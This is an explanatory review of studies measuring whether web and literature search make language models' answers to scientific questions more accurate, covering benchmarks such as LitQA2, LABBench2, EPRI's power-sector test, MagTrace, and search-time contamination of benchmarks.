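# Does Web Search Improve Language Models' Answers to Scientific Questions?

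## How a model answers a scientific question from memory, from the web and from the literature

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by training on a large collection of documents. It can answer a scientific question from what it learned in training, or it can look something up first. The big developers now offer a search tool with their models, and scientists use such tools to find and summarise research. Researchers can test whether searching makes the answers more accurate, and whether it makes a model more or less likely to decline a question it cannot answer.

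LitQA2 is a set of expert-written questions whose answers are in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. One question is about newborn male mice injected with NIF, a glycoprotein that a dog hookworm produces. After the injection, the mice's microglia, the immune cells of the brain, engulf less material than usual, and the task is to name the neurotransmitter transporter they take up less of. The answer is VGlut2, a protein that loads the neurotransmitter glutamate into vesicles at synapses. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) shows the question next to the passage that contains the answer.

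That passage is deep in a *Cell Reports* study by Carina Block and colleagues, which is mainly about air pollution and stress during pregnancy. In a supporting experiment, the team injected NIF into the brains of week-old mice and found less VGlut2 inside the microglia a day later. Someone who read only the opening pages, which cover autism and air pollution, would learn nothing about NIF.

### From memory

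In closed-book answering, the model receives only the question, with no search or documents, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. Block's paper may well have been in the training data, but the model probably learned a result that appears in one paragraph of one paper much less well than a fact that recurs in thousands of documents.

The main danger of this route is that the model can produce a fluent answer either way. The original question offers six transporters plus the option "not enough info", so a blind guess among the transporters is right one time in six. Removing the options makes guessing harder but doesn't stop it. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) put 91 LitQA2 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without the options or search. The model answered all 91, most of them incorrectly.

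### From the open web

A web search tool sends a query to a general search engine and returns pages, or extracts of pages, from the open web. Products differ in how much of the search the model controls. Microsoft describes a fast mode, in which the tool receives the user's question unchanged and the model answers from the top-ranked sources, and a slower mode, in which the model manages the search. In the slower mode, the model is an agent, choosing over several steps when to search, what to open and when to answer. The mouse question needs an agent unless the first page of results happens to contain the necessary information, which is unlikely.

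The agent first has to decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, its Claude models search when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside their training data. They answer directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as "science fundamentals". The mouse question could fit either category because it reads like textbook biology but depends on a single paper. Models sometimes skip a search they need. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) gave four OpenAI and Anthropic models 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who now holds an office. The models searched on between 87.5 and 93.9 percent of the questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

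The model then writes a search query. "NIF" is also the usual abbreviation for the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, so a query that keeps the abbreviation but leaves out microglia could return results about nuclear physics. Kale had two annotators sort a sample of searches that ended in a wrong answer. On questions about older, fixed facts, 50 to 60 percent of the failures, depending on the model, came from queries that left out a name or a condition or were for something slightly different. These were general questions, and expert questions may well be harder to phrase because of their aliases and abbreviations.

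The search engine then ranks pages, mostly by how relevant and prominent they look, without checking whether they are right or detailed enough. The open web holds the *Cell Reports* article, a 2020 Duke University dissertation with the same title, *Prenatal Environmental Stressors Impair Postnatal Microglia Function and Adult Behavior in Males*, and a news story, Vahaba's *Air Pollution and Stress Alter Brain Development and Social Behavior*. A story for general readers is unlikely to mention a hookworm protein. In Kale's sample, outdated, low-quality or insufficient sources accounted for 23 to 40 percent of the failures on fixed facts and 40 percent or more on recent ones.

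A web search can also turn up the test questions themselves. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, paid biologists to answer LitQA2 questions with full use of the internet and noticed that some scores had jumped above 90 percent. Data aggregators had copied part of the question set from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Google had indexed the copies. When a model's search tool finds a benchmark's questions or answers in this way, the problem is called search-time contamination.

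The search tool often gives the model only a snippet, a short extract, instead of the whole page. OpenAI lets developers choose how much of the search results its models see, and by default it caps the amount of text a search can return. The extract that looks most like the question may not contain the answer. The opening paragraphs of Block's paper, for example, discuss microglia, synapses and differences between males and females at length.

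*Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* tests re-rankers, which are models that sort passages by relevance to a question, on LitQA2 questions with about 145 passages each. For 31 percent of the questions, some wrong passage matched the question's wording clearly better than the right one did. One open re-ranker put a correct passage first for 47 percent of these questions, compared with 92 percent of the rest.

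An agent can recover from a bad snippet by opening the page or rewriting the query. OpenAI's reasoning models can search for a string inside a page, so an agent that opened the *Cell Reports* article and looked for "NIF" should find the right paragraph. According to Anthropic's guide, a single-fact question typically takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. But the agent may still fail if the paper is behind a paywall, the developer has capped the number of searches, or it accepts the news story and stops searching too early.

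A second search seldom seems to help when the first has failed. Kale allowed each model two searches per question. On the recent facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 76 percent of the time when it searched once and 27 percent when it searched twice; for GPT-5 the figures were 81 and 69 percent. This doesn't show that searching again makes answers worse, since harder questions presumably prompt the second search.

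Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. Basing an answer on retrieved text is called grounding. The risk at this step is that the model misreads the text. In Block's experiment, the amount of VGlut2 inside the microglia fell while the number of VGlut2 synapses rose by about 20 percent, and a careless summary could easily swap the two. Kale's annotators found that wrong answers despite good evidence were the least common kind of error, making up 11 to 17 percent of failures on fixed facts.

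Readers can only partly check an answer from its citations. Anthropic's tool quotes at most 150 characters of each cited source, and OpenAI notes that its models often consult more pages than they cite. A link may also lead to a page about the right study that lacks the detail it is cited for.

### From the literature

Literature search covers only a curated collection of scholarly papers. The EMBL researchers built theirs, Librarian, on Europe PMC, a free index of the life sciences with 40.7 million abstracts from the PubMed database, 11.9 million full-text articles and 1.2 million preprints.

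For the mouse question, it would work roughly like this. A language model turns the question into up to seven keyword queries, which can cover a protein's different names or restrict the organism. Each query returns up to 50 records. The software removes duplicates, splits every available full text into paragraphs and ranks the paragraphs by the words they share with the question. A language model then reads the top-ranked paragraphs, in which every sentence is numbered, and returns the numbers of the relevant sentences. The answering model receives those sentences and the details of the papers they come from.

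A literature search can fail because of wrong queries or wrong passages, just as a web search can. Its own weakness is that the collection may lack the paper. Europe PMC has only the abstract for many paywalled articles, and LitQA2 questions are designed to be unanswerable from an abstract. The EMBL team could fetch the source paper's full text for only 91 of 199 LitQA2 questions. Block's paper is open access, so the mouse question has a better chance than most of being answered this way.

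Librarian makes a single round of searches, but PaperQA2, the agent that Skarlinski and colleagues built in 2024, could search repeatedly. It searched by keyword, had a model summarise each promising passage and score its relevance out of ten, and then looked up the papers that the best papers cited and the papers that cited them. It used about 14.5 papers per question. When the team replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps, accuracy fell significantly.

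In a curated collection, somebody has decided which kinds of document may enter, but the individual papers may not have been vetted. Europe PMC, for example, includes preprints, which authors post before peer review. The open web is uncurated, because a general search engine indexes almost anything it can reach, from forum posts to company brochures. Searching the web and searching the literature overlap, though, because the open web also includes journals, preprint servers and the official pages of health agencies, and because developers can restrict a web search to chosen sites. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 permitted sites, and its own example permits PubMed, the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration while blocking Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

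### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

To compare the routes one has to decide how to score a system that declines to answer. Declining because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient is called abstention. Suppose a test has N questions, the system answers A of them, and C of those answers are correct. Then:

- coverage = A / N
- precision = C / A
- accuracy = C / N

An abstention counts as not correct in the accuracy figure. Multiplying the first two quantities makes A cancel, (A / N) × (C / A) = C / N, so accuracy equals coverage times precision. The same accuracy can therefore come from very different behaviour. Here are three invented systems on a test of 100 questions:

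| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| System B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| System C | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 45% |

Systems A and B are both 60 percent accurate, but a scientist may prefer A because it gives half as many wrong answers and abstains more often. A wrong answer can lead someone to order the wrong antibody or plan an experiment around an effect that doesn't exist. After an abstention, they only have to look for the answer elsewhere.

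The choice between A and C depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, A is worth 60 − 20k and C is worth 45 − 5k, so C is better when k is above 1. Someone who checks every answer against the paper anyway would set k well below 1 and choose A for its higher coverage.

PaperQA2 and the biologists in the study by Skarlinski and colleagues were about equally accurate on LitQA2, at 66.0 and 67.7 percent. But PaperQA2's precision was higher, at 85.2 percent against the biologists' 73.8 percent, because it declined to answer more often.

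Some tests include questions that nobody could answer from the available evidence. LitQA2 has a few, and Skarlinski and colleagues counted "insufficient information" as the correct response to them, so the simple formula above holds only for the answerable ones. Unanswerable questions are useful because a system that always answers will get them all wrong. They also help to distinguish a system that abstains when evidence is missing from one that simply abstains often.

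Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among the answers a well-calibrated model marks as 80 percent certain, about 80 percent are correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that claims 90 percent certainty on 100 answers and gets 70 right has a calibration error of 0.2. Good calibration lets a scientist choose the coverage by keeping the answers above some level of confidence and treating the rest as abstentions.

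Researchers take three positions on web search. The first is that it makes a model's scientific answers far more accurate than answering from memory. The second is that it helps, but less than test scores suggest. The third is that the open web is the wrong source because unvetted pages lack the rigour that scientific conclusions need.

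## The case that web search makes scientific answers more accurate

Supporters of web search argue that textbooks repeat the basics, but working scientists often need a detail that one team measured once, such as which part of a protein a drug binds to or how much a mutation slowed a cell's growth. A model may be unable to recall a detail that rare even if it saw the paper in training. Larger models probably remember more, but no model can recall a paper published after its training.

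With a search tool, the model can find the paper and read it instead of remembering the detail, and models have become good at reading. If this is right, search should help a lot with facts that appear in a single paper.

### Questions with a single source

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built LitQA2 to test whether AI systems can find facts of this kind. According to Skarlinski and colleagues, staff and outside experts wrote multiple-choice questions about papers from the previous 36 months. A good question had to depend on the main text and require some reasoning about the paper, and it couldn't simply quote a sentence from it. The wrong options had to sound plausible and could come from the same paper, such as other genes it discusses.

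The writers also tried some draft questions on ChatGPT to check that it couldn't already answer them. They often searched Google Scholar to see whether the exact statement came up too easily, and reworded the question if it did. The team then threw out any question that an AI system or a person answered from a different source. Ideally, each answer appears only once in the entire literature, which is why so many of the questions, like the one about the hookworm protein, concern a minor result partway through a paper about something else.

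### What the 2024 experiments found

FutureHouse first published the questions as part of LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology tests, and models did far worse on them than people. FutureHouse attributed this partly to the test conditions, since many of the tasks need tools and the models had none, while the human experts could use whatever they liked.

Later in 2024, Skarlinski and colleagues ran PaperQA2 on all 248 questions, and it declined 21.9 percent of them. Using retrieval, it matched the biologists' accuracy, at 66.0 percent, and beat their precision, while models without tools had done far worse on the same test. The nine biologists had PhDs in biology or a related science, or were working towards one. They had up to a week for each set of questions, could read papers through their institutions and earned between $3 and $12 a question, depending partly on their scores. The standard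 deviation of their accuracy was about 12 points.

The team had tuned PaperQA2 on 147 of the questions, which could have inflated its score. To check for this, they wrote the other 101 questions after finishing most of the engineering, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Skarlinski and colleagues also tested the first version of PaperQA, two commercial search products (Perplexity and Elicit) and several leading models without retrieval. Every retrieval system except Elicit beat the models without retrieval on both accuracy and precision. But being able to search did not guarantee finding the answer, and results varied widely among the retrieval systems. The first PaperQA got 36.7 percent right, little more than half of its successor's score.

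This is good evidence that retrieval helps, but weaker evidence that web search does. PaperQA2 searched scholarly papers, not the open web. The products also ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from search.

### One model with and without the web

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) measured the effect of search by holding the model fixed, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and changing only what it could look up to answer 91 LitQA2 questions. The test left out the multiple-choice options, so the model had to produce the gene, number or structure itself, usually in a few words. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and with the key passage from the source paper. It accepted synonyms and equivalent numbers and treated "insufficient evidence" as an abstention.

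The percentages below come from the study, and the counts follow from them:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 16 | 75 | 0 | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 64 | 20 | 7 | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |

Web search produced 48 more right answers and 55 fewer wrong ones, so it is better however much weight a reader gives to wrong answers. With 91 questions, the margin of sampling error on each accuracy figure is 8 or 9 percentage points, which is small compared with the 53-point gap between them.

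The closed-book result also suggests that memory fails more because the facts are rare than because they are new. The last LitQA2 questions came out in 2024, so the source papers are at least two years older than the experiment. All 91 papers are available in full through Europe PMC. Many were probably in GPT-5.4's training data, but the model still got five in six questions wrong.

Some features of the design probably inflate web search's score. A web tool can probably read most of the source papers for these 91 questions, whereas many of the papers for the 108 that the team dropped may be behind paywalls. A few of the 64 right answers may also come from leaked copies of LitQA2. The team doesn't describe its web search tool, so it's unclear whether the model saw whole pages or only snippets. On the other hand, the model had instructions to answer only from the search results, so it couldn't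 use facts it remembered, which probably lowered its score by a few points.

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, found a gap of about the same size on 199 LitQA2 questions, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Accuracy rose from 38.7 percent without tools to 87.4 percent with their agent, Munin, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 41 to 57 points. Munin searches a research group's own collection of papers as well as online sources, so the gain can't all be attributed to web search. When they switched off outside network access, which blocks both web search and online scholarly databases, accuracy fell by 17 to 21 points. That is a fair guess at what going online adds for a group that already has a good library.

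### Patents, trials, databases and figures

Papers are only one source of scientific facts. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has more than 1,900 tasks, some of which depend on patents, clinical trials, biological databases or papers' supplementary files. Domain experts wrote most of the literature questions and had to make sure they could be answered only from the intended source. For example, a question about a figure should not be answerable from the surrounding text. Models have to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list.

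The team ran leading models with and without tools, which here means mainly web search and code execution (the ability to write and run a program). Code execution matters most for tasks such as manipulating DNA sequences, so an average over the whole benchmark overstates what search alone contributes. Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, run by the company behind the benchmark, gives these averages:

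| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 14.6 |

Newer models have since replaced all five. The differences in scores also may not come entirely from the tools, because the runs with tools used a high reasoning effort setting, which lets a model think for longer, and the leaderboard lists no such setting for the runs without tools. Most of the averages with tools cover only 14 of the 15 task sets.

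The gains differ widely between kinds of task. Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped most clearly on papers, patents and clinical trials. Supplementary files benefited too, but scores stayed well below those for the main text of papers. Figures and databases also remained hard. The best score on the leaderboard for each kind of source shows how far apart they are:

| Source of the answer | Questions | Best score |
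|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 120 | 93.3% |
| Patents | 121 | 90.9% |
| Text of papers | 168 | 85.1% |
| Tables in papers | 100 | 70.0% |
| Databases | 86 | 45.3% |
| Figures in papers | 101 | 42.6% |
| Supplementary files | 125 | 36.8% |

GPT-5.2 without tools answered only 7.0 percent of the database questions correctly, according to the *LABBench2* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. A rerun in June 2026 gave 5.8 percent. The best database score, 45.3 percent, came from a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Still, the scores suggest that tools help a good deal with databases, though models still get more than half of the questions wrong. In the same rerun, GPT-5.2 with tools scored 79.9 percent on the text of papers, close to the original 81.5 percent, so those results seem stable.

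*ScholarSearch* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 223 questions written by students at Peking University. The questions cover at least 15 disciplines, and many need several searches in a row. GPT-4o answered 3.59 percent correctly, and its search version 18.83 percent. The smaller GPT-4o mini answered 2.24 percent correctly, and its search version 10.31 percent. The search versions got about five times as many questions right, but even the better one failed to answer about four in five correctly. OpenAI released the search versions as separate models, so they may differ from the ordinary ones in more than the ability to search.

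### Why some kinds of question gain more than others

The accuracy of a model that searches depends on whether it finds the right document and on what it does in each case:

accuracy = P(right document found) × P(correct given found) + P(not found) × P(correct given not found)

Call the four quantities on the right f, r, 1 − f and w, and call closed-book accuracy m. Suppose that a failed search leaves the model no worse off than if it had answered from memory, so that w equals m. Then the gain from searching is

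f × r + (1 − f) × m − m = f × (r − m)

Web search makes answers much more accurate when it usually finds the relevant document, the model can read that document, and the model's memory is poor. The gain shrinks if any of these conditions fails.

In the EMBL experiment, m was 0.176 and the gain was 0.527. Even if GPT-5.4 read every paper perfectly (r = 1), f would have to be 0.527 / 0.824, or about 64 percent. If it answered correctly from nine in ten of the papers it found (r = 0.9), f would be about 73 percent. Web search must therefore have found the right paper, or another page with the answer, for around two-thirds of the questions or more, which is impressive because the question writers tried to make the facts hard to find.

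Web search probably helps even more with questions about patents and trials. Patent offices and trial registries publish long, detailed records on public web pages, and each record has its own number, which makes it easy to find. So f and r are high, and m is low because few models would remember such records.

Table questions isolate the effect of f, because Laurent and colleagues tested them both with and without giving the model the paper. GPT-5.2 Pro got 70.0 percent of them right when it had to find the paper. On Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* leaderboard, where the model receives the paper with the question, it scored 80.0 percent with tools and 82.0 percent without. If memory contributes nothing, then f is about 0.70 / 0.80, or 88 percent. Tools added little once the model had the paper, because it no longer had to search for it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.0 percent with or without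 tools, though Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 81.0 to 88.0 percent with them.

The same goes for laboratory protocols that contain a deliberate error. On Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard, the model again receives the document, and tools raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.6 to 61.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 53.6 to 58.4 percent. Finding the error takes judgement about how experiments work, which a search can only partly supply.

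On questions about figures in papers, GPT-5.2 scored 42.6 percent when it had to find the paper, 64.4 percent when it was given the paper, and 66.3 percent when it was given only the image. A perfect search tool would raise its score, but the model would still get about a third of the questions wrong because it misreads the figures.

Much of the data in biological databases appears only after someone fills in a query form, and general search engines handle such records badly. The model also has to pick the right entry among several with similar names. Supplementary files come as spreadsheets, PDFs, images and other formats that a search tool may not open.

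Better tools help most where models have trouble finding the information. *BioMedArena* (2026) reports that a richer set of biomedical tools raised the scores of six Gemini and Claude models by 38 points on supplementary files, 42 on databases and 52 on tables, from between 10 and 25 percent to between 50 and 65 percent. The extra tools added less than 10 points on papers, patents and trials. The baseline already scored 75 to 93 percent on those, so it probably included some form of search. Literature search alone doesn't help with databases, because papers seldom repeat what a database entry contains. On LAB-Bench's multiple-choice database questions, GPT-5.4 scored 37.5 percent without retrieval and 36.2 percent with passages from Europe PMC.

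Developers can work on f and r separately. Skarlinski and colleagues found that PaperQA2 reached the source paper significantly more often when it followed citations, which raised f. Accuracy also rose significantly when a model examined ten passages per question instead of one, but improved only slightly between ten and 30. When smaller models summarised the passages, accuracy fell below its level with no summaries at all, so finding the right passage isn't enough if the model reading it isn't capable enough.

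The assumption that a failed search does no harm can also be wrong. Fischer and colleagues tried the simplest kind of retrieval, which hands the model the five passages that best match the question and asks for an answer. On all three of their models, this did worse than answering from memory. In terms of the formula, w had dropped below m. The models tended to answer even when the passages weren't sufficient, and irrelevant text presumably steered them away from things they knew. The full expression for the gain is

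f × (r − m) − (1 − f) × (m − w)

and the second part is the price of bad searches. To take invented numbers, suppose m is 0.39, search finds the right passage 30 percent of the time, the model then answers 90 percent correctly, and a wrong passage cuts its accuracy to 10 percent. The first part is worth about 15 points and the second costs about 20, so the model would do better not to search. The large gains belong to systems that search well, and an agent that can notice a poor result and try again has a clear advantage.

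Questions that need several documents are harder still. If a search finds each document 80 percent of the time, independently, a model that needs three documents will find all of them only 51 percent of the time. This may partly explain the low scores on ScholarSearch. Fischer and colleagues point to PaperArena, a test that requires agents to combine several computer science papers. The best system scored 38.78 percent, while PhD-level experts scored 83.50 percent. The case for web search is strongest for questions about single facts.

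### Does the gain carry over to other scientific questions?

The main objection is that these tests were built by selecting questions on which memory fails. Zhou and colleagues kept a question only if the model Grok 3 got it wrong without searching. LitQA2's question writers checked drafts against ChatGPT and aimed for obscure results. Such selection pushes m towards zero, which makes the gain, f × (r − m), about as large as it can be, just as selecting questions on which search fails would make search look useless.

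Models also answer some scientific questions very well from memory and reasoning. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions that PhD-level experts wrote to be hard to answer with a quick search. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39 percent in November 2023, when the expert baseline was 70 percent, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent two years later, which leaves at most 8 points for any tool to add.

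Nobody should expect search to add 53 points on scientific questions in general, because the average gain depends on the mix of questions. If a fifth of a laboratory's questions were like LitQA2 and search added 53 points on those and 2 points on the rest, the overall gain would be about 12 points. That would still be worth having, but it is much smaller than the headline gain.

But the objection is about the size of the gain, and much of the case still holds. If the questions had been hard only for the models the question writers tested them on, newer models should have learned to answer them. That happened on GPQA, but on LitQA2, GPT-5.4 still got only 17.6 percent right from memory, roughly two years and several generations after ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 helped screen the draft questions. The selection picked out a kind of question that scientists ask, one that depends on recalling a measurement,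 and better reasoning does little for these questions, though it closes the gap on problems that a model can work out.

For ScholarSearch's second filter, Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two commercial research agents, Grok's DeepSearch and Gemini's Deep Research, failed to answer. This removed the questions that search answers easily, so it lowers scores both with and without search.

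Supporters can add that the questions scientists ask a search tool probably involve obscure facts more often than scientific questions in general do. A virologist, for example, is more likely to look up the dose another team used, or whether anyone has tried a particular mutation, than basic facts about viruses. This is plausible, but none of these benchmarks measures how often real questions depend on a single source, and the average gain depends on that frequency more than on anything else.

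## The case that web search adds less than the scores suggest

Researchers who doubt the large gains mostly accept that search helps, but they question how much of the measured improvement would carry over to a scientist's ordinary questions. A strong model's training may already cover the field, and a quick search may return the right general answer without the specifics. Some of the score may also come from search tools that find the test questions online, or from agents that use the web to confirm a guess.

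### A field the models already know

The smallest gains come from electrical engineering. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit in California, tested leading models on the kind of questions a utility's engineers ask. For the test, 94 power-sector experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, using public sources that include the institute's own reports (EPRI, 2025). Unlike LitQA2's writers, they asked about everyday knowledge in their field.

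The test had three phases. Models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then answered the same questions with web search. In the third phase, they wrote short answers to a subset of the questions, which the team had rewritten without the options (EPRI, 2026). Each model went through each phase three times.

EPRI puts the gain from search at 2 to 4 points. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from three weeks before the release, lists the scores for each model. Each score is the median of three runs, and a hard question counts three times as much as an easy one.

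| Model | Multiple choice, from memory | Multiple choice, web search | Short answers, web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

Search added 0 to 4 points here, and the model with the lowest accuracy without search gained the most. This fits the earlier formula for the gain from searching, because high accuracy without search left little room for improvement.

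But the lack of room for improvement doesn't explain everything. Answering from memory, the four models missed a combined 54 points, and search recovered six of them, or about 11 percent. On LitQA2, search recovered nearly two-thirds of what GPT-5.4 had missed. With search, all four models scored 88 percent, whatever they had scored from memory. For the remaining questions, the answers may be in reports that search engines rank badly, experts may disagree about the answers, or the questions may require engineering judgement that no page supplies. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

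EPRI also warns that search can bring in irrelevant or misleading content, and an average score can hide the errors this causes. Grok 4's unchanged score could mean that search changed none of its answers, or that it spoiled as many as it corrected. The EPRI Journal therefore advises utilities that use web search to check the quality of the retrieved content separately from the quality of the answers.

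Supporters of search can reply that multiple choice makes memory look better than it is, because a model can recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. Average accuracy fell by about 27 points when the options were removed. If memory alone does much worse on short answers, search has more room to help there, and engineers usually ask questions without listing possible answers.

The models also had web search in the short-answer phase, though, and still lost between a third and a half of the marks. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came fourth of the five systems ranked in E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, even though the company's main product is a search tool. All the models in the table now have stronger successors, but EPRI still describes web search as helping, "but only slightly", on *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, which covers short answers as well as multiple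 choice and adds new models as they appear.

### Eighteen magnetic materials

Web search can also raise a model's score while making its answers less useful. Sun and Peng (2026) found this in *MagTrace* when they asked models about the magnetic order of materials. Each magnetic atom in a crystal acts like a tiny bar magnet, and the magnetic order is the pattern in which these magnets point. In a ferromagnet they all point the same way, and in an antiferromagnet they point in opposing directions and cancel out.

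"Antiferromagnetic" covers many patterns, so physicists also give a propagation vector, three numbers that describe how the pattern repeats from one unit cell to the next. A value of (0, 0, 0) means every cell looks the same, while (0, 0, ½) means the magnets reverse from each cell to the next along one axis. A calculation of a material's properties has to start from a particular pattern, which an answer without the vector doesn't supply.

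Sun and Peng compiled an answer key for 18 materials from published papers, then ran Claude Sonnet 5 six times on each material in three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model answered from memory. In the single-search condition, a program searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, once for the material's name followed by "magnetic structure" and gave the model the abstracts it returned, typically 67. In the third condition, the model worked as an agent called MagTrace that could search four scholarly databases repeatedly, read the free full text of up to 20 papers and compare the magnetic orders they reported.

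None of the three conditions used the open web, so the experiment is evidence about literature search and bears on web search only by analogy. An abstract is a lot like a search-result snippet, since it gives a paper's main claim and leaves out most of the numbers.

The total score runs from 0 to 1 and combines four parts:

| Part of the score | Weight | Closed-book | Single search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
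| Correctness of the orders reported | 45% | 0.536 | 0.743 | 0.874 |
| Detail of the correct orders | 25% | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.730 |
| Most confident answer is a currently accepted order | 15% | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| Citations exist and support the claim | 15% | 0.425 | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| Total | | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 |

A single search improved every score except detail, which fell by 0.31. Detail counts for 25 percent of the total, so this drop lowered the total score by about 0.08 and offset more than a third of the gains elsewhere. The model left the propagation vector out of 85 percent of the orders it reported after a single search, compared with 32 percent from memory and 50 percent when it worked as an agent.

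Part of the 85 percent comes from the extra orders the search turned up. The model reported 372 orders after a single search and 158 from memory, and many of the additional ones were for thin layers or crystals under pressure, which abstracts tend to mention only in passing. But the loss also appears among the orders that matched the answer key, where the model's marks for the vector averaged 0.87 from memory and 0.42 after the search. The model had probably learned some of these vectors in training but left them out because the abstracts didn't mention them.

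Of the 108 closed-book answers, which the model gave from memory, 49 scored zero for correctness, compared with seven for the single search and one for the agent. In 43 of those 49, the model gave a wrong answer with some confidence. For the compound FePS₃, it named the right kind of order every time but gave the wrong vector, (0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 1, ½). Sun and Peng could check the citations for some of the closed-book orders, and a quarter of these cited only titles that matched no paper in the databases.

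Sun and Peng then repeated the experiment with three stronger models, running each three times per material:

| Model | Closed-book | Single search | Agent | Agent's lead over closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 | 0.291 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.679 | 0.701 | 0.853 | 0.174 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.828 | 0.055 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.831 | 0.026 |

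The agent scores about the same with every model, while closed-book scores rise towards the agent's as models get stronger. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the agent's lead over closed-book answering is within the uncertainty. Both also scored slightly higher closed-book than after a single search, though that difference is within the uncertainty too. The stronger models could recall the vectors for materials such as FePS₃, which Sonnet 5 had got wrong. If the pattern holds, a simple search could make answers to well-studied questions worse as models improve.

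This case has good counterarguments. The agent had the highest average with every model and clearly beat the single search each time, so the loss of detail comes from shallow searching. The narrowing gap may also reflect a limit in the test. For one material, Ba₂YReO₆, the agent's most confident answer followed a 2025 study newer than the answer key's source, and it lost marks for this in five of six runs. An answer key made from published papers also favours memory, because models can learn the papers in training. Results on LitQA2 show that stronger models don't absorb every kind of fact at the same rate.

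The experiment is small. The agent's designers built the test and changed several scoring rules after reading the answers. The three conditions ranked in the same order before and after the changes, but the single search's lead over memory grew from 0.038 to 0.128, so the size of that lead depends heavily on the scoring rules. The agent used more databases than the single search, read full texts and could search repeatedly, and the results don't show which of these differences restored the detail.

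To save effort, MagTrace stops when three searches in a row find no new paper on the material. For Ba₂CeIrO₆, this rule often ended the search before it reached the neutron study that settles the material's magnetic order, and none of the six answers cited that study. An earlier version without the rule cited it in five.

### Finding the test instead of the evidence

Search-time contamination is a different kind of problem, because it affects the measurement and not the tool. A benchmark question might be on a website next to its answer, which won't be true of a scientist's own question. The leak of LitQA2 onto data aggregators was an early example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often such contamination occurs on six sets of medical and scientific questions.

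They distinguish three levels. The mildest is benchmark metadata leakage, in which the search results include links to sites that host tests, such as a data-sharing site, a page of exam flashcards or an address containing the benchmark's name. A program detects it by checking each link against a list of known sites and keywords.

Question-context leakage occurs when the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer. To find such pages, Wang and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divided its length by the length of the question.

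Explicit answer leakage means that a page contains both the question and its answer. Here a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether pages leaked answers. It could flag a page only if a long stretch of the question appeared word for word with the correct answer, so a similar case with a patient of a different age didn't count. When people checked its judgments on 160 questions, every page it had flagged was a real leak, and it had found 83 percent of the leaks.

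Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches and page visits anyone can inspect. The first four columns of figures below come from the study or its counts. The last column, calculated from the same counts, gives the score after dropping every question whose answer leaked.

| Test | Questions | Search off | Search on | Answer leaked | Search on, leaked questions dropped |
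|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% | 91.1% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% | 94.6% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% | 84.9% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% | 40.3% |
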